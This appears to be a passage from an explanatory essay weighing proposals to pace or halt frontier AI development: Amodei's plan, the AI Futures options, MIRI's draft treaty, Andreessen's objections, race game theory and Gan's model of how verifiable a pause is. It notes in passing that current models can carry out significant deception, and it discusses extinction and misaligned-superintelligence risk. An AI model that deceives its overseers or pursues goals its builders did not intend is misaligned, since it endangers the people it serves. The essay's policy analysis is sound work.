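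In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) repeated his forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He added another personal reason for wanting progress, having survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. Yet he argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). A full two-year delay would change his medical forecast to seven to twelve years.

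Amodei expects the extra time to help because researchers can learn so much from today's models. He didn't sign the 2023 call by Elon Musk and others for a six-month pause. He now says that the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or carry out significant deception, so there was less to study. In terms of Bostrom's timing rule, he is claiming that safety progress has become fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. The claim is plausible, but nobody has measured that progress.

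His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk backed the call, and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But only the second and third steps would slow progress, and both need other companies or governments to cooperate.

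*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed principles for legislation. Amodei argued that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. With the right choices, he wrote, people could make the risks "very small". He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

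### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used in his model, has suggested four ways to pace a company. According to Gan, they are:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a delay of perhaps nine months before a company may use a new model for its own AI research;
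- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% a month, with outside assessors judging it.

The second option leaves 5% of computing power for building stronger models. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses 50% for this, and cutting that to 5% slows research to about a third of its speed. The scenario's 18 months of development would become about 33. Medical researchers could still use existing models, and might get access more easily, because customers' share of computing power would rise from 45% to at least 70%.

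The group estimates that the strict safety rules, which include the risk cap, would still leave about a 40% chance of catastrophe. The cap would depend heavily on the assessors' judgment, because nobody can measure a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe the way an inspector can count the chips used for training.

Even a 40% risk is enormous, which helps explain why the group wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026) argued on 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United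 States could without losing.

Under Plan A, the group's preferred deal, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040. That would delay superintelligence by at least five years. But throughout the pause, people could use AI about as capable as the one Amodei expects to cure most diseases. If he is right about what such an AI can do, Plan A would delay few of those cures after 2035.

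### A halt that could last decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a halt before AI gets that far. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which both men helped lead, have drafted a treaty to achieve this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, "potentially decades" from now.

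Under the draft treaty, countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total and monitor those that use more than 10²². They would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Because better methods can make a model more capable without more chips, the treaty would restrict some research as well.

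People could keep using existing AI, but the treaty's limit on training new models is low. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download, took about five times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The limit could affect medicine too. The model Evo 2, which has 40 billion adjustable values, was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, twice the limit. A new medical model of that size would need an exemption or a higher limit, and countries would have to agree on which biological research was safe.

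Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

The earlier comparison of deaths from delay with deaths from extinction gives a rough test of each proposal. It counts only people alive today, and it overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes superintelligence would prevent every death.

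| Proposal | Delay to superintelligence | Deaths during the delay, at most | Cut in extinction risk that would justify it | Gain its supporters expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | None yet | None | None | Ability to slow down later |
| Amodei | 1 to 2 years | 62 to 124 million | 0.8 to 1.6 points | Risk "greatly" reduced |
| AI Futures risk cap, treated as a one-year pause | 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 points | From 75% to about 40% |
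| Plan A | At least 5 years | 310 million or more | 3.9 points or more | Very small remaining risk |
| MIRI treaty, if the halt lasts 20 years | 20 years | 1.2 billion | 15.5 points | Superintelligence only once it is safe |

The last row is harder to justify than Scher and colleagues imply. For people alive today, eliminating a 10% risk is worth a delay of at most about 13 years. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, that limit doubles to about 26 years. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, or who counts future generations, could accept a wait of more than a century. But someone who puts the risk at 10% and counts only people alive today has good reason to prefer a shorter pause.

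### The case against slowing down

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, took the opposing view. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". He meant deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and soldiers' mistakes in war.

The first half of Andreessen's claim is probably right, because a long enough delay would almost certainly lead to someone's death. But the same reasoning applies to haste. A launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone would kill 80 million people on average, more than die from all causes in a year. If delay is a form of murder, taking an avoidable risk of that size must be too. His argument therefore works only for someone who thinks the risk is very small or that waiting wouldn't reduce it.

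President Trump gave a different reason for refusing to slow down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The strongest form of the argument is that a government that slows its own companies might hand the most powerful technology in history to China, and get no safety in return, if China doesn't slow down too. Amodei largely shares this fear. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to protect American models from theft.

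Those conditions look to Beijing like a US attempt to stay ahead. Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that the aim was to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China has little reason to agree to stop while the United States restricts its access to chips.

An example shows why both countries may race even if both would rather not. Suppose a shared future is worth 50 points to each country, winning the race alone is worth 100, and losing or dying is worth nothing. Racing carries a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 90 points on average and pausing is worth 50. If the rival races, racing is worth 45 and pausing is worth nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and average 45 points, although both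 would have got 50 by pausing.

The result changes if winning alone is worth less. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could make the world so rich that a country would gain little by taking everything. If winning alone is worth only 60 points, racing against a paused rival is worth 54 at a 10% risk and 48 at a 20% risk. Above a risk of about 17%, neither country gains by breaking a joint pause, which is worth 50. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so both need a way to check that the other has paused.

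Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the winner doesn't matter, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want what its builders want. "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," they write in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of If Anyone Builds It. If they are right, there is nothing to gain by racing for the prize in the example. But a government that considers alignment fairly easy will still care a great deal about who wins.

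### How a pause could favour the reckless

A pause can also make things worse if it stops careful developers but not careless ones. If a law applied only to companies that say they are building AGI, a careful company that uses the term would have to stop, while a careless one could carry on by calling its system a business assistant. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear a similar race to the bottom between countries, in which those that take shortcuts on safety grow faster and the others lower their standards to keep up.

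Even a well-designed national rule can backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind. If only the leader limits its monthly risk, or makes its companies use older AI models for research, the overall chance of a catastrophe rises even though the leader is less likely to cause one. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up.

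Slowing down now could also lead to a faster jump later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that improving AI methods sooner might leave less room for a sudden leap once AI automates research, and give people more time to adapt. This is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause. It differs from the slowdown Lifland wants because it would speed up research today so that the most dangerous period unfolds more slowly.

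These objections are strongest against a pause by one company or one country. Scher and colleagues agree that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a deal between the United States and China might hold for only a couple of years unless other countries joined. Scher and colleagues conclude that the halt has to be global, while Andreessen's supporters can conclude that a halt isn't worth trying. The choice between these conclusions depends largely on whether countries can enforce an agreement.

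### Why growing computing power weakens an agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons even though neither trusted the other, because each could check what the other was doing. A pause in AI development would need similar checks that could detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond.

In a November 2026 paper, Gan calculates how long that warning would last. The rival in his main example is six months behind and gets about 81% of its early progress by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival gradually runs out of new ideas to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. At the start of a joint pause, the leader therefore has up to a year to discover a secret project and restart its own work.

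But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so after two years a secret project could use 16 times as much. Research becomes about four times as fast, while copying doesn't speed up at all. As a result, the rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7.

With less warning, inspectors have to look harder, and inspection becomes more expensive. Each country will stay in the agreement only while the safety it gains is worth more than that expense. In Gan's example, this stops being true when the warning falls below about 6.9 months.

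| Conditions | How long both countries can gain from cooperating |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Not at all |

All of these periods are shorter than Plan A's five-year pause, and far shorter than the decades MIRI's treaty might need. They would be long enough for Amodei's extra year and, under the better conditions, would also be long enough for his second.

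An agreement could last longer if it also limited the number of new chips, because growth in computing power shortens the warning time. Plan A and MIRI's treaty would both track chips, which would make such a limit easier to enforce. But the limit would also hinder the grand goals, because hospitals and climate researchers use the same chips. A limit that left enough chips for existing medical AI would slow the race without stopping that work.

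The direction of the result matters more than the exact number of months, because Gan invented the values each country places on winning and on safety, and he counts the money spent on inspections but not the secrets inspectors might learn. He also assumes the rival has much less computing power. If it had as much as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and preventing a secret project would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Waiting to negotiate could therefore make a deal harder if China's computing power catches up in the meantime.

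### Who gains from each position

Many of the people in this debate have money or a career at stake. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Alberto notes that some readers took it as marketing. Warning of danger makes a company's technology look powerful. Amodei later promised investors that several major diseases would soon be relics, and promising cures makes a company look valuable.

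A slowdown might protect the companies that are already ahead. If the leaders agree on limits and governments make them law, a newcomer may have to obey expensive rules that didn't exist when the leaders were growing. Andreessen made this charge in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", where he compared some supporters of AI regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. His own firm stands to profit from fewer rules. But a slowdown could also cost Anthropic revenue, so the share sale alone doesn't explain why Amodei would ask for one.

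Anthropic's strategy has another problem. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which the company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and so pushes rivals to copy its practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies usually become interested. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but points out that it requires Anthropic to build frontier AI, which also pushes its rivals to build faster.

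Critics of speed also have a stake in the debate. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a policy specialist with Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Researchers whose salaries depend on concern about extinction have a reason to believe in the danger, and people who have published a book predicting it would find it embarrassing to change their minds. AlgorithmWatch wants attention to shift to present harms, which it works on itself.

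These interests matter most when outsiders can't check a claim themselves. Only Anthropic and OpenAI fully know how their unreleased models behave, so a company that reports good results just before a share sale deserves more scrutiny than one with nothing to sell. An AI safety group that chooses which alarming experiments to publish deserves the same scrutiny.

But readers can check many of the central arguments without trusting the people who make them. About 62 million people die each year whether or not Andreessen owns shares in AI companies, and a rival with more chips can catch up faster regardless of who funded the research on this. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with the claims that only insiders can check, provided that the companies can't dismiss them for reporting bad news or stop them from publishing it.
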